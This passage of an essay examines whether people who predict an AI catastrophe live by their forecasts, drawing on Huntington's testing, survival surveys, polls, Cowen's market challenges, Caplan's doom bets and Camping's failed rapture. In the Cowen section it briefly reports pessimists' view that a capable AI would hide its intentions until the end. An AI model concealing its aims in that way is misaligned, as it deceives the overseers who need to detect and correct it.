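Oster and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people feel pleasure or dread about the future before it arrives. As long as people are uncertain, they can believe something more hopeful than the evidence supports, but they then have to plan as though that belief were true. They can keep the belief by overlooking signs they would rather not see, without deliberately deceiving themselves.

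Suppose that being healthy with the right plan scores 1, being ill with the right plan scores 0, and having the wrong plan lowers the score by 0.5 in either case. Someone has a 70% chance of being ill. If only the outcome matters, planning for health scores −0.05 on average and planning for illness scores 0.15, so they should plan for illness.

Now suppose that looking forward to an outcome counts 0.4 times as much as the outcome itself. If this person believes they are healthy, they look forward to a score of 1, which adds 0.4 and brings the healthy plan's total to 0.35. Planning for illness only makes sense to them if they believe illness is at least 50% likely. The best score they can then look forward to is 0.25, which adds only 0.1 and brings the illness plan's total to 0.25. The healthy plan now scores higher, although the chance of illness is still 70%.

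In general, if δ is the weight on looking forward and Φ is the cost of the wrong plan, people will plan for health until the chance of illness passes

p* = 1/2 + δ(1 + Φ)/(4Φ)

With Φ at 0.5, the thresholds are:

| Weight on looking forward (δ) | Chance of illness above which people plan for it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.4 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 95% |

The model also explains why so few people take the test. A bad result would take away their hope for the rest of their healthy years. When Oster and colleagues fitted the model to their data, they estimated that making the test free would raise the share who take it from 5% to only 10%.

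Something similar may happen with AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% and enjoys looking forward to old age could reasonably plan for an ordinary future. They would also have a reason to avoid alarming articles. If they think running out of money at 70 is worse than dying with unspent savings, planning for an ordinary future could be reasonable at even higher estimates. They could then be truly afraid and still pay into a pension, because paying in helps them enjoy the present.

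Oster and colleagues note that a separate model of wishful thinking makes similar predictions, so the model is not the only possible explanation. They also argue that people who hold these hopeful beliefs aren't making a mistake, since the beliefs make their own lives better overall. That defence is weaker when the beliefs also harm other people. They give the example of HIV, where it may be right to encourage testing because the result also matters to others.

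### Ordinary mistakes about survival

Most people have no special reason to expect an early death, but many misjudge their chances of survival. *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019) found that young Americans underestimate these chances and old ones overestimate them. In the survey, described in an earlier draft, nearly 5,000 people aged 28 to 78 used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how likely they were to live another one, two, five or ten years.

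People who made larger errors about their survival chances were more likely to save nothing or rely too heavily on credit cards, even after the researchers allowed for income and education. Survival beliefs were linked to saving at least as strongly as financial literacy was. These are correlations, and researchers can't ethically test for cause by persuading people that they will die young. The survey suggests that some of the errors arose because young people gave too much weight to rare, dramatic deaths such as plane crashes.

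Heimer and colleagues put these beliefs into a standard model of lifetime saving, in which the young saved 26% less than they would have if they had known their true chances of survival. In the earlier draft, the shortfall was only 10% by retirement. Both figures are model predictions, not measured savings, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the model's design.

The survey also raises doubts about whether people mean the probabilities they give. On average, 38-year-old men underestimated their chance of surviving one more year by more than 10 percentage points. If they faced a 10% risk of death every year, only about 4% of them would live another 30 years. Yet people were much less gloomy when asked directly how long they expected to live. The average 28-year-old woman expected to reach 84, only two years below the official projection.

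Few men who put their chance of dying within a year at 10% are likely to write a will right away. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 20% may be just as unlikely to plan around it. Better information may not help much either. Heimer and colleagues gave half of their respondents the true survival figures, but this made no strong difference to what they believed about their own chances.

### Fear of AI among the public

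Many people who have never worked on AI now say they fear it could end humanity. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in late October 2025, and according to Android Central, most thought AI would surpass ordinary people's abilities and might one day destroy humanity.

Expecting extinction "one day" is a weak reason to change a pension. Someone who expects it in 200 years still has good reason to save, but can give the same answer as Nate Soares, who thinks extinction more likely than not within ten years.

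Other answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll suggest that many people have more urgent worries. Among respondents, 71% were concerned about being able to afford groceries, 60% felt more anxious about their finances than a year earlier, and about two-thirds called their own economic situation fair or poor. Someone with nothing left at the end of the month can't respond to fears about AI by saving less for retirement, and may have no money for a bucket list either.

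How many people seem afraid depends on the question. In an earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned that AI would end the human race and 27% were somewhat concerned. More people were concerned about at least four other possible causes of extinction. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people choose up to three causes they thought most likely. People chose nuclear war most often (55%), compared with 34% for climate change and 26% for a pandemic. People who have feared nuclear war for decades may have learned to carry on regardless, and may treat AI the same way.

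General fear of AI may not affect people's plans for their own lives. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March 2025, but that fewer people now expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry. For someone choosing a course or deciding how much to save, their industry's prospects may matter more than a distant threat to everyone.

To learn whether anyone has changed their life because of AI, researchers would need to survey the same people several times, rather than once, about their forecasts, savings and family plans. The timelines update that Kokotajlo's team published in November 2026 would make a useful test. If people who shortened their own timelines after reading it then saved less than similar people who didn't, the evidence that expectations change behavior would be much stronger than it was for nuclear war.

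### A private illness and a shared catastrophe

Someone who tests positive for Huntington's disease knows what will probably kill them and roughly when. Even Soares is much less certain about AI. People worried about AI are more like the untested participants, who mostly carried on as if they were healthy. Unlike those participants, though, they have no test that could tell them whether what they fear will happen.

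Known carriers also have reasons to act that people expecting an AI catastrophe don't. Carriers can expect years of disability before they die, so it makes sense to retire and travel while they are still well. A sudden AI catastrophe would kill healthy people, who would have no such decline to plan around. But carriers also have a reason to save that extinction would remove, because their savings can support a spouse or child after they die.

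Friends and employers usually make allowances for someone with a fatal diagnosis, but not for someone with a high doom estimate. That person's employer may still enrol them in the pension scheme, their friends still plan weddings two years ahead, and they have to explain themselves whenever they do something different. They may believe the forecast and still go along with everyone else because it is easier.

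AI also differs from nuclear war and Huntington's disease because the fear of losing a job to it can make people save more, which may cancel out their wish to spend before a catastrophe. Their savings would then barely change, even though the forecast had affected their decision in two ways.

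## Does the way people live show that they mean it, or that they are right?

Critics often treat ordinary behaviour, such as saving for retirement, as a sign that people who warn of an AI catastrophe don't believe their own warnings. Some also take it as evidence that there is little danger.

These critics tend to merge three questions: whether a person is sincere, whether they are well calibrated (so that the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time), and whether their conduct fits their belief. The answers can differ for the same person. Daniel Ellsberg sincerely expected a nuclear war, and his refusal to pay into a pension fitted that belief, but the war never came. Someone with a carefully reasoned doom estimate of 70% might still pay into a pension only because they never got round to stopping. A man who sells bunkers may privately, and wrongly, think the danger is nonsense.

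### Bloom's question to a professor

The psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was about a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct within about ten years. The professor got laughs by explaining how an AI could use bitcoin to bribe people into making a supervirus. Afterwards, Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided answering. Bloom accepted that the answers were none of his business, but he suspected that the professor didn't want to admit that his views "had no effect at all on how he lived his life".

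The question was fair. Talking about extinction costs nothing and can win a speaker attention, whereas pension contributions cost money. A belief this extreme should also change almost anyone's plans, including how much they save. But Bloom never learned the answer, only that a man he had just met didn't want to discuss his finances.

The blog post *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026) makes the same charge against everyone who forecasts an AI catastrophe. It claims that none of them have changed their lives, just as religious people who expect a blissful afterlife don't look forward to dying. This is false as a general claim, since Soares and Kokotajlo have both stopped saving for retirement. It may be true of most people with high doom estimates, but nobody has counted how many of them have changed their lives.

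How strongly a normal life counts as evidence about someone's sincerity depends on their forecast. The likelihood ratio measures this strength. It is the share of sincere people who would live normally divided by the share of insincere people who would. Suppose that 95% of people who only pretend to fear AI live normally. Among people who truly believe there is a 99% chance of extinction within ten years, perhaps 20% would live normally, out of habit or for the sake of their families. The likelihood ratio is then 20/95, or about 0.2. An observer who was 50% confident that the professor was sincere should lower that to 17% on learning that he saves as usual.

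Among people who truly put extinction at 20%, perhaps 90% would live normally, because their best plan has hardly changed. Learning that someone who claims this estimate lives normally should therefore lower an observer's confidence that they mean it only from 50% to 49%. These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar contrast.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that if people say the world will definitely end very soon, others should check whether they are acting on that belief. If they say only that it might end and that nobody knows when, he thinks many normal choices still make sense, and the check easily turns into a "gotcha". He also rejects critics' argument that they can ignore a danger because nobody will stake their life on it. A 10% chance of everyone dying would be an excellent reason to regulate AI, even if it were too small to change one person's pension plans.

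People can also fail to act on a belief without faking it, as those at high risk of Huntington's disease did. The philosopher Neil Levy points out that some beliefs, such as that unsupported objects fall, affect almost everything a person does. Other apparent beliefs seem to stay compartmentalised, with little influence on behaviour or even on the person's other conclusions. Bloom's professor may have held his 99% this way. Mowshowitz thinks many people who worry about AI do something similar, but considers it far from the worst way to cope, because they lose some value but avoid despair and financial ruin.

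### Cowen's challenge to short the market

The economist Tyler Cowen asks AI pessimists whether they are "short the market", meaning that they will profit if share prices fall. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he reported that many of them tell him nobody can short the apocalypse. Cowen replied that prices should start to fall well before the end, as signs of trouble build up, so an investor could take the profit then and spend it on relieving suffering in Somalia for the last few years.

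Some pessimists told Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise, because a capable AI would hide its intentions. He thought this weakened their position. If prices won't fall in advance, then apparently nothing in the next twenty years will persuade any more investors of the danger. He asked how the pessimists could know something that no one else would learn from twenty more years of evidence and argument.

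Cowen then listed ten common replies in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), including "Why should I have to gamble?" and "But I don't know when the world is going to end!" He called them all "first-order wrong", meaning that better versions might exist but people were using these to avoid thinking. He found it odd that people who teach themselves about so many subjects had not learned finance. He added that market prices gave basically no support to predictions of doom, and that this should embarrass the pessimists whether or not they should short the market.

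In August 2026 Cowen offered an easier version in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, which advises worried people to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that would pay out only in a severe crash, and to keep the rest of their money in shares. A put is a contract that lets its owner sell shares at a set price, so it becomes valuable if the market falls far below that price. If the crash never comes, the buyers can think of the puts as insurance they didn't need. Cowen suspects that people who refuse know deep down that AI won't turn out so badly.

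He was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it will kill everyone. Shorting shares would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, similarly explains that people worried about AI safety believe AI will become transformative and might then kill everyone, and that the first belief matters more to an investor. They mostly advised Yglesias to buy, including shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and the advice paid off. He admits it is a little embarrassing that their view of the market looks so much like the optimists'.

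Cowen's puts partly meet this objection, because the buyer still owns shares and gains from a boom. They make financial sense only if a crash is likely enough to come while money is still useful. Suppose that puts return 20 times their price in a severe crash and nothing otherwise, and that an investor sees a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly at 5 percentage points a year. If every path to extinction begins with such a crash, the puts break even on average. If only a fifth of the paths do, they return 20% of their price. Ordinary crashes would raise that return, and people sensibly buy insurance that loses money on average. But $5,000 a year is a lot for someone earning $50,000 to pay for cover against one kind of disaster.

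People can also lose money by betting too early on something that does happen. A reader who took the challenge seriously looked up a fund that gains when markets become more volatile, and found that it had lost 90% of its value in about five years. When the Covid pandemic sent volatility soaring, the fund recovered only to its level of about three and a half years before. Anyone who had bought it earlier than that to prepare for a pandemic would have lost money despite being right that one was coming.

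In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen returned to the claim that there will be no warning. He noted that the people who make this claim are already worried, so they are crediting themselves with foresight that they expect almost no one else to gain, even after a series of expensive cyberattacks. And if the world does end suddenly, someone who used savings to buy puts will not have had to live any less well.

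His last point is correct for anyone who would never have spent the money. But the argument about foresight has a gap, because an investor whom the pessimists persuade has nowhere safer to put the money. Cash and bonds are as useless as shares after extinction. That investor might sell some shares to pay for a better life now, which would lower prices a little. But if AI companies are earning huge profits, prices could keep rising even as more investors come to fear the technology. So people can expect others to see the danger without expecting a crash. Those who expect a visible crisis first, with banks and markets still working, have much less excuse for ignoring Cowen's advice.

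Bryan Caplan, an economist who often challenges people to bet on what they say, rejects this kind of market test altogether. His blog post *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option* uses the example of someone who predicts that unemployment will fall to 4%. Critics might say that this person should borrow all they can to buy shares. But if investors already expect the same fall, share prices already reflect it and the shares are no bargain. Similarly, if a pessimist and the sellers of puts agree on how likely an AI crash is, the pessimist has no reason to expect a profit from buying them.

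### The interest-rate test

If investors already agreed with the pessimists, some other price should show it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for the answer in interest rates. If people save less because they expect extinction or rapid growth, fewer of them will lend and more will try to borrow, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. In the standard model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is roughly

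r = ρ + h + γg

Here ρ (rho) is ordinary impatience, h is the hazard rate of extinction, g is the growth rate of spending per person, and γ is the same number as in the saving rule. With ρ at 1%, g at 1.5% and γ at 1, the interest rate is 2.5% if nobody fears a catastrophe. A hazard of 3% a year would raise it to 5.5%, and growth of 10% a year with no hazard would raise it to 11%.

Actual rates were far lower. When the three economists published their argument, the ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, so buyers agreed to get back about 30% of their money's purchasing power in 2071. The economists concluded that investors did not assign a high probability to either explosive growth or extinction over the next 30 to 50 years.

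Their test can't distinguish people who expect abundance from people who expect extinction, because both expectations push interest rates up. High rates would have fit Elon Musk's forecast as well as Soares's, so low rates count against both.

The test is also not sensitive enough to detect a moderate doom estimate. If every investor saw a 20% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, that risk would add only about 2.2 percentage points to the interest rate. The American ten-year rate had risen by more than that in under a year, from below −1% to 1.6%, without any comparable change in opinion about AI. Fear of losing wages could also hide the effect, since people who save in case they lose income push rates down.

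Pension funds are among the biggest buyers of long-term British bonds, which they need to match the pensions they have promised. They would probably keep buying them whatever their managers thought about AI. A few investors with better information might not move the price much either. An investor who bets that rates will rise makes a profit only once other investors change their minds, and may run out of money first. One critic drew a comparison with Covid, when someone who had foreseen the pandemic would still have struggled to predict that share prices would plunge and then climb even more steeply.

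Even so, if many rich and well-informed people expected the world to end soon, interest rates would probably reflect it. The low rates were good evidence that investors did not share the pessimists' forecast, but weaker evidence that the forecast was wrong. Superforecasters, AI experts and the public have all recently underestimated how fast AI would progress, and investors may have done so too. The figures also date from before most of that progress. And interest rates can't show whether Bloom's professor was sincere.

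### Caplan's bets on the end of the world

Caplan's preferred test is a direct bet between two people. Since nobody could collect winnings after extinction, he pays the pessimist first. The pessimist can enjoy the money in the meantime, and repays Caplan a larger sum if the world doesn't end.

In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan (2017) called Yudkowsky's fear of AI "fanciful" and announced their bet on it. Caplan paid $100 at once. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI acting against human wishes has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. He would also win if somebody deliberately used a controllable AI to destroy the world.

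Let p be the chance that Yudkowsky never has to pay, and r the real return he could earn on the $100. Over 13 years the money would grow to 100(1 + r)^13, and he should expect to pay 200(1 − p). In plain expected money, the bet benefits him if

p > 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

The threshold is 35% with a real return of 2%, but only 6% with a return of 5%. At about 5.5%, $100 doubles in 13 years, so Yudkowsky could profit even if he had no fear of AI. Caplan said he saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

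The bet reveals little about Yudkowsky's doom estimate because it works like a loan. Someone who can borrow more cheaply from a bank should turn the bet down even if they are sure the world will end, while someone whose only other credit charges 10% after inflation should accept it even if they think AI is harmless. Yudkowsky also had another purpose, not entirely serious, which he asked Caplan to announce: he was trying to use Caplan's unbroken record of winning bets to save the world.

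Greg Colbourn, who supports the protest group PauseAI, was the next person to take up the offer. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying him $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. Assuming the bet lasts four years, the thresholds show that its shorter period makes it a much more demanding test.

| Bet | Doom estimate above which it pays, at a 2% real return | At a 5% real return |
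|---|---|---|
| $100 against $200 over 13 years | 35% | 6% |
| $250 against $500 over 4 years | 46% | 39% |

If Colbourn saw no risk of AI doom, he would need a real return of about 19% a year to profit from the bet. His doom estimate for 2030 is probably above 40%, but the bet alone doesn't show this, because he has said that he makes such bets mainly for reasons other than profit.

In 2024 Colbourn had made a larger bet. His opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn promised to pay him €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if Colbourn or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. He put his chance of never having to pay at about 50%, which is close to break-even before counting any return on the money. He mainly wanted to show how serious he was, and he thought €10,000 would do far more good for PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 would at the end of 2027. When readers told him that a loan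 would be cheaper, he said that banks wouldn't lend to someone with his irregular income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but that wouldn't have shown how serious he was.

One reader reasonably complained that people who accept poor odds for publicity make bets less useful as a guide to what anyone believes. Colbourn's willingness to pay for attention is good evidence that he means what he says, but because of it, readers can't calculate his doom estimate from his bets.

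Larger bets are difficult to arrange because they depend on trust. Colbourn offered to bet as much as $250,000 but had difficulty finding a way to guarantee payment. He wanted to be paid first so that he would have extra money to spend before the end, and locking the repayment away in advance would have left him with nothing extra. Without that guarantee, his opponent would have to trust him to repay the debt, even though he expected to die before it was due.

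*You can't really bet on doom* gives other reasons why pessimists decline to bet. They can be right about the catastrophe but wrong about the date. Someone who bets on collapse between 2028 and 2030 may see an economic boom in those years, lose the bet, and then die in a catastrophe in 2032. Profits may also be worthless if banks and communications fail. Different disasters call for opposite preparations, so a person who fears nuclear war, a slow loss of human control and a sudden takeover has no single bet to make. Pessimists also can't expect credit for a correct forecast, because nobody would survive to give it.

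Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last few years, which he says anyone who took the forecast seriously would obviously do. But someone with a doom estimate of 30% will probably still be alive when the loan is due, so heavy borrowing is not an obvious choice for them.

Bets on earlier events avoid most of these difficulties. Bet On It's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a wager on whether economic growth will become extraordinary within twenty years. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks his side would have lost in every previous twenty-year period. Both men can expect to be around to settle the bet. However, it tests whether AI will transform the economy, so a person can win it without being right about extinction.

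Another proposal is for pessimists to bet that governments will restrict AI, for example by halting the construction of new data centres. If they won, they would expect to live long enough to spend the money. But such a bet ties up money that could have supported a campaign for the restriction, and it gives whoever takes the other side a financial reason to campaign against it.

### Why sacrifice persuades people

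Giving up a career or a pension seems to answer the critics better than any $100 bet could. Such an act is a costly signal if an insincere person would not think it worth doing. Someone who is only pretending will readily say that the world is ending, but will rarely give up a comfortable retirement to support the claim.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that people have evolved to look for this kind of evidence. Humans learn most of what they know from each other, so anyone who gains by spreading a false belief can exploit them. Henrich argued that learners protect themselves by paying attention to acts that a speaker would have reason to avoid if they believed something else. If a neighbour says an unfamiliar mushroom is good to eat, people are more likely to believe it after seeing the neighbour eat one. He used this idea to explain how painful rituals and martyrdom help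 religions to spread.

A neighbour who eats a mushroom they say is safe gives better evidence for their claim than a martyr does, because a poisonous mushroom would make them ill. Giving up a pension doesn't test whether AI is dangerous, since the danger is the same whether or not Nate Soares has a retirement account.

Suppose 10% of sincere pessimists make some drastic sacrifice, but only 0.5% of pretenders do. The likelihood ratio for sincerity is 20, so an observer who sees a person make the sacrifice should raise their estimate that the person is sincere from, say, 50% to about 95%. But sincere pessimists can't see the future, so those who are wrong will make the sacrifice as often as those who are right. The likelihood ratio for the truth of the forecast is therefore 1, and an observer who already knew the person was sincere should not change their estimate of the danger.

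A sacrifice can still matter indirectly if the observer had doubted the person's sincerity, because an expert's honest opinion is some evidence of danger. Suppose a real danger would convince 30% of experts and an imaginary one 20%. If an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, learning that a randomly chosen expert is convinced should raise that estimate to about 27%. A sacrifice can prove that the expert is convinced, but even a very painful one can't raise the estimate further. There is less reason to raise it even that far when a journalist has gone looking for the most extreme example.

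Economists measured this kind of sincerity in 2011. Harold Camping, a preacher on the evangelical network Family Radio, had announced that the rapture would take place on 21 May and the world would end on 21 October (Religioscope, *Apocalypticism experiment finds believers forego economic incentives in their end times beliefs*, 2013). Before the first date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered some of his followers a choice between money before 21 May and different amounts after it (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012).

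The method works because a person who expects the world to end on a particular day has no use for a cheque that arrives the following week. Someone who takes $5 now over $50 later acts as though they have less than a 10% chance of being able to spend the later money. But people could also make that choice because they are impatient or suspect that the economists will never pay. The researchers therefore also studied members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, who believe in the return of Christ but do not set a date.

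Camping's followers gave up the larger later payments, and raising the amounts made little difference, while the Adventists were generally willing to wait. The followers evidently meant what they said. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) described their study as the first, to their knowledge, to use financial incentives to find out what religious people believe.

The experiment shows that a sincere belief can be false. Camping's followers passed a test of sincerity that would have satisfied Bloom and Caplan, but the Rapture they expected on 21 May did not happen.

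The same offer would reveal almost nothing about someone who fears AI. Camping had given an exact date, and his followers were sure of it. A person who sees a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, with the risk spread evenly, has only about a 0.6% chance of dying in it during the next month. Based on that risk alone, they should prefer $5.03 in a month to $5 today. If they wait for the larger sum, as nearly everyone would, their choice is consistent with their forecast.

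### How groups talk themselves into certainty

Camping's followers are also the standard cautionary example about calibration. Sincere, intelligent people can persuade each other of something false, and those who have made sacrifices for it may be the last to notice the mistake.

A close group can become overconfident about doom without anyone lying. Suppose a person who puts the chance of imminent doom at 10% learns that ten thoughtful friends are convinced of it. If each friend reached that view independently, and was twice as likely to reach it if doom was imminent as if it was not, the person's estimate should rise to 99%. But if nine of the friends simply trusted the tenth, only one opinion counts as evidence, and the estimate should rise to just 18%. People inside the group often can't tell whether their friends' views are independent, because friends who have copied a view tend to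 repeat the arguments for it as though they had worked them out themselves.

Mowshowitz thinks something like this has already happened among people worried about AI. He describes an earlier period when Cate Hall and, by another person's account, dozens of others acted on beliefs that made little physical sense and had spread mostly through their social circle. Hall later admitted publicly that she had been very wrong. Mowshowitz admires her for this and asks his readers whether the same thing is happening again, to their forecasts as well as their behaviour.

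Sharing a house and a workplace with other pessimists makes this more likely. So does giving something up because of a forecast, since people who have done so are reluctant to admit the forecast was wrong and may look for a reason it was right after all. When Camping's date of 21 May passed, he decided that it had been "an invisible judgment day" and that the world would still end in October, according to a New York Times report quoted in Aphelis' *If six o’clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes*. A sacrifice that convinces onlookers that a person is sincere can therefore make that person a worse source on whether the danger is real.

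The older emotional pain that Valentine sees behind some people's dread could distort their judgement too. *Consider chilling out in 2028* compares the fear of AI to a microphone for that pain, so people describe the danger in whatever way gets the most attention, rather than as accurately as they can. Valentine accepts that a community where this wasn't happening might find that hard to prove. This seriously weakens the charge, because people who were afraid for good reasons might be unable to answer it.

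Such diagnoses apply equally well to people who doubt the danger. Someone whose career or investments depend on AI has a motive to think the danger is far-fetched, and people who have publicly dismissed it for ten years would find it embarrassing to change their minds. These diagnoses give people on either side a reason to examine arguments they would rather not hear, but they don't help much in deciding how dangerous AI is.

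### What one life can test

Pessimists can also reply that a single life is a poor test of a probability. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, someone who put the chance at 20% has seen the result they thought most likely. An observer who had considered 20% and 1% equally good estimates should now favour the 1%, but only by 55 to 45. Bloom's professor could not use this defence, because the same ten years would favour an estimate of 1% over his 99% by 99 to 1.

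The long record of failed doomsday predictions is weaker evidence than it appears. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so even careful predictions can appear in the record only as failures. It still makes sense to distrust people who keep naming new dates, but smaller predictions with earlier dates, such as when AI will be able to do a certain job, are a better test of a forecaster's calibration. Even then, someone who is very good at predicting what AI can do may be poor at predicting what it will do to people.

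A sacrifice can also be the right choice when it is made and look foolish later. If the saver in the earlier example believes there is a 70% chance of extinction, she should take the trip instead of paying into the pension. By that estimate, she still has a 30% chance of reaching old age short of money. Her relatives would be wrong to call the decision irrational just because she survived.

Camping's followers could say the same. Choosing the money before 21 May was rational for people who were certain the world would end that day. Their mistake was to base that certainty on one man's calculations from the Bible. Anyone who defends a sacrifice as right when it was made has to show that the forecast was reasonable on the evidence available then, and the sacrifice itself isn't evidence of that.

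### The double bind

Critics call people with high doom estimates insincere if they pay into a pension and fanatical if they empty it, and sometimes the same critics make both charges. *You can't really bet on doom* describes an imaginary pessimist who tries to satisfy a sceptical official or funder. He has spent his retirement savings on a debauched farewell tour, a factory for turning petroleum into glucose and a bunker full of weapons, and he gives half his income to PauseAI. The sceptic apologises for having doubted him, then backs away.

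This dilemma is hardest for people trying to change policy. Officials listen more readily to someone who looks like a conventional professional, which usually means having a conventional professional's house, clothes and pension. A researcher who stops saving to show they are sincere may persuade a few critics but lose the attention of the officials who could reduce the danger.

Mowshowitz says that satisfying "people who ask why you haven't burned your bridges" is a really bad reason to burn them. If the forecast is wrong, the critic who asked loses nothing, while the person who acted on it may have no savings. Even if the sacrifice convinces the critic that the person is sincere, it is hardly any evidence about AI, so the critic can still reasonably reject the forecast.

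Ordinary conduct may be some evidence against a person's sincerity, and drastic conduct may be some evidence against their judgement. Critics can consistently make both complaints because sincerity and judgement are different questions. But nobody can consistently treat both kinds of conduct as evidence that AI is safe, because a critic who would lower their estimate of the danger in either case could have lowered it before learning how the person lives. Suppose a critic puts the danger at 10% and thinks a professor worried about AI is equally likely to be paying into his pension or not. If hearing that he pays would lower the critic's estimate to 8%, hearing that he doesn't would have to raise it to 12%.

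Pessimists have to follow the same rule. They can't cite Soares's missing pension contributions as a reason to fear AI and then call it irrelevant that most of his colleagues are still paying in. Someone's work and donations are often better evidence of sincerity than their pension, because a person with a moderate doom estimate has good reason to keep saving but less reason to ignore the problem. Even this evidence is imperfect, since jobs in AI safety also bring salaries, friends and status. If Bloom had seen his professor's bank statements, he would still have had to ask how the professor arrived at 99%.
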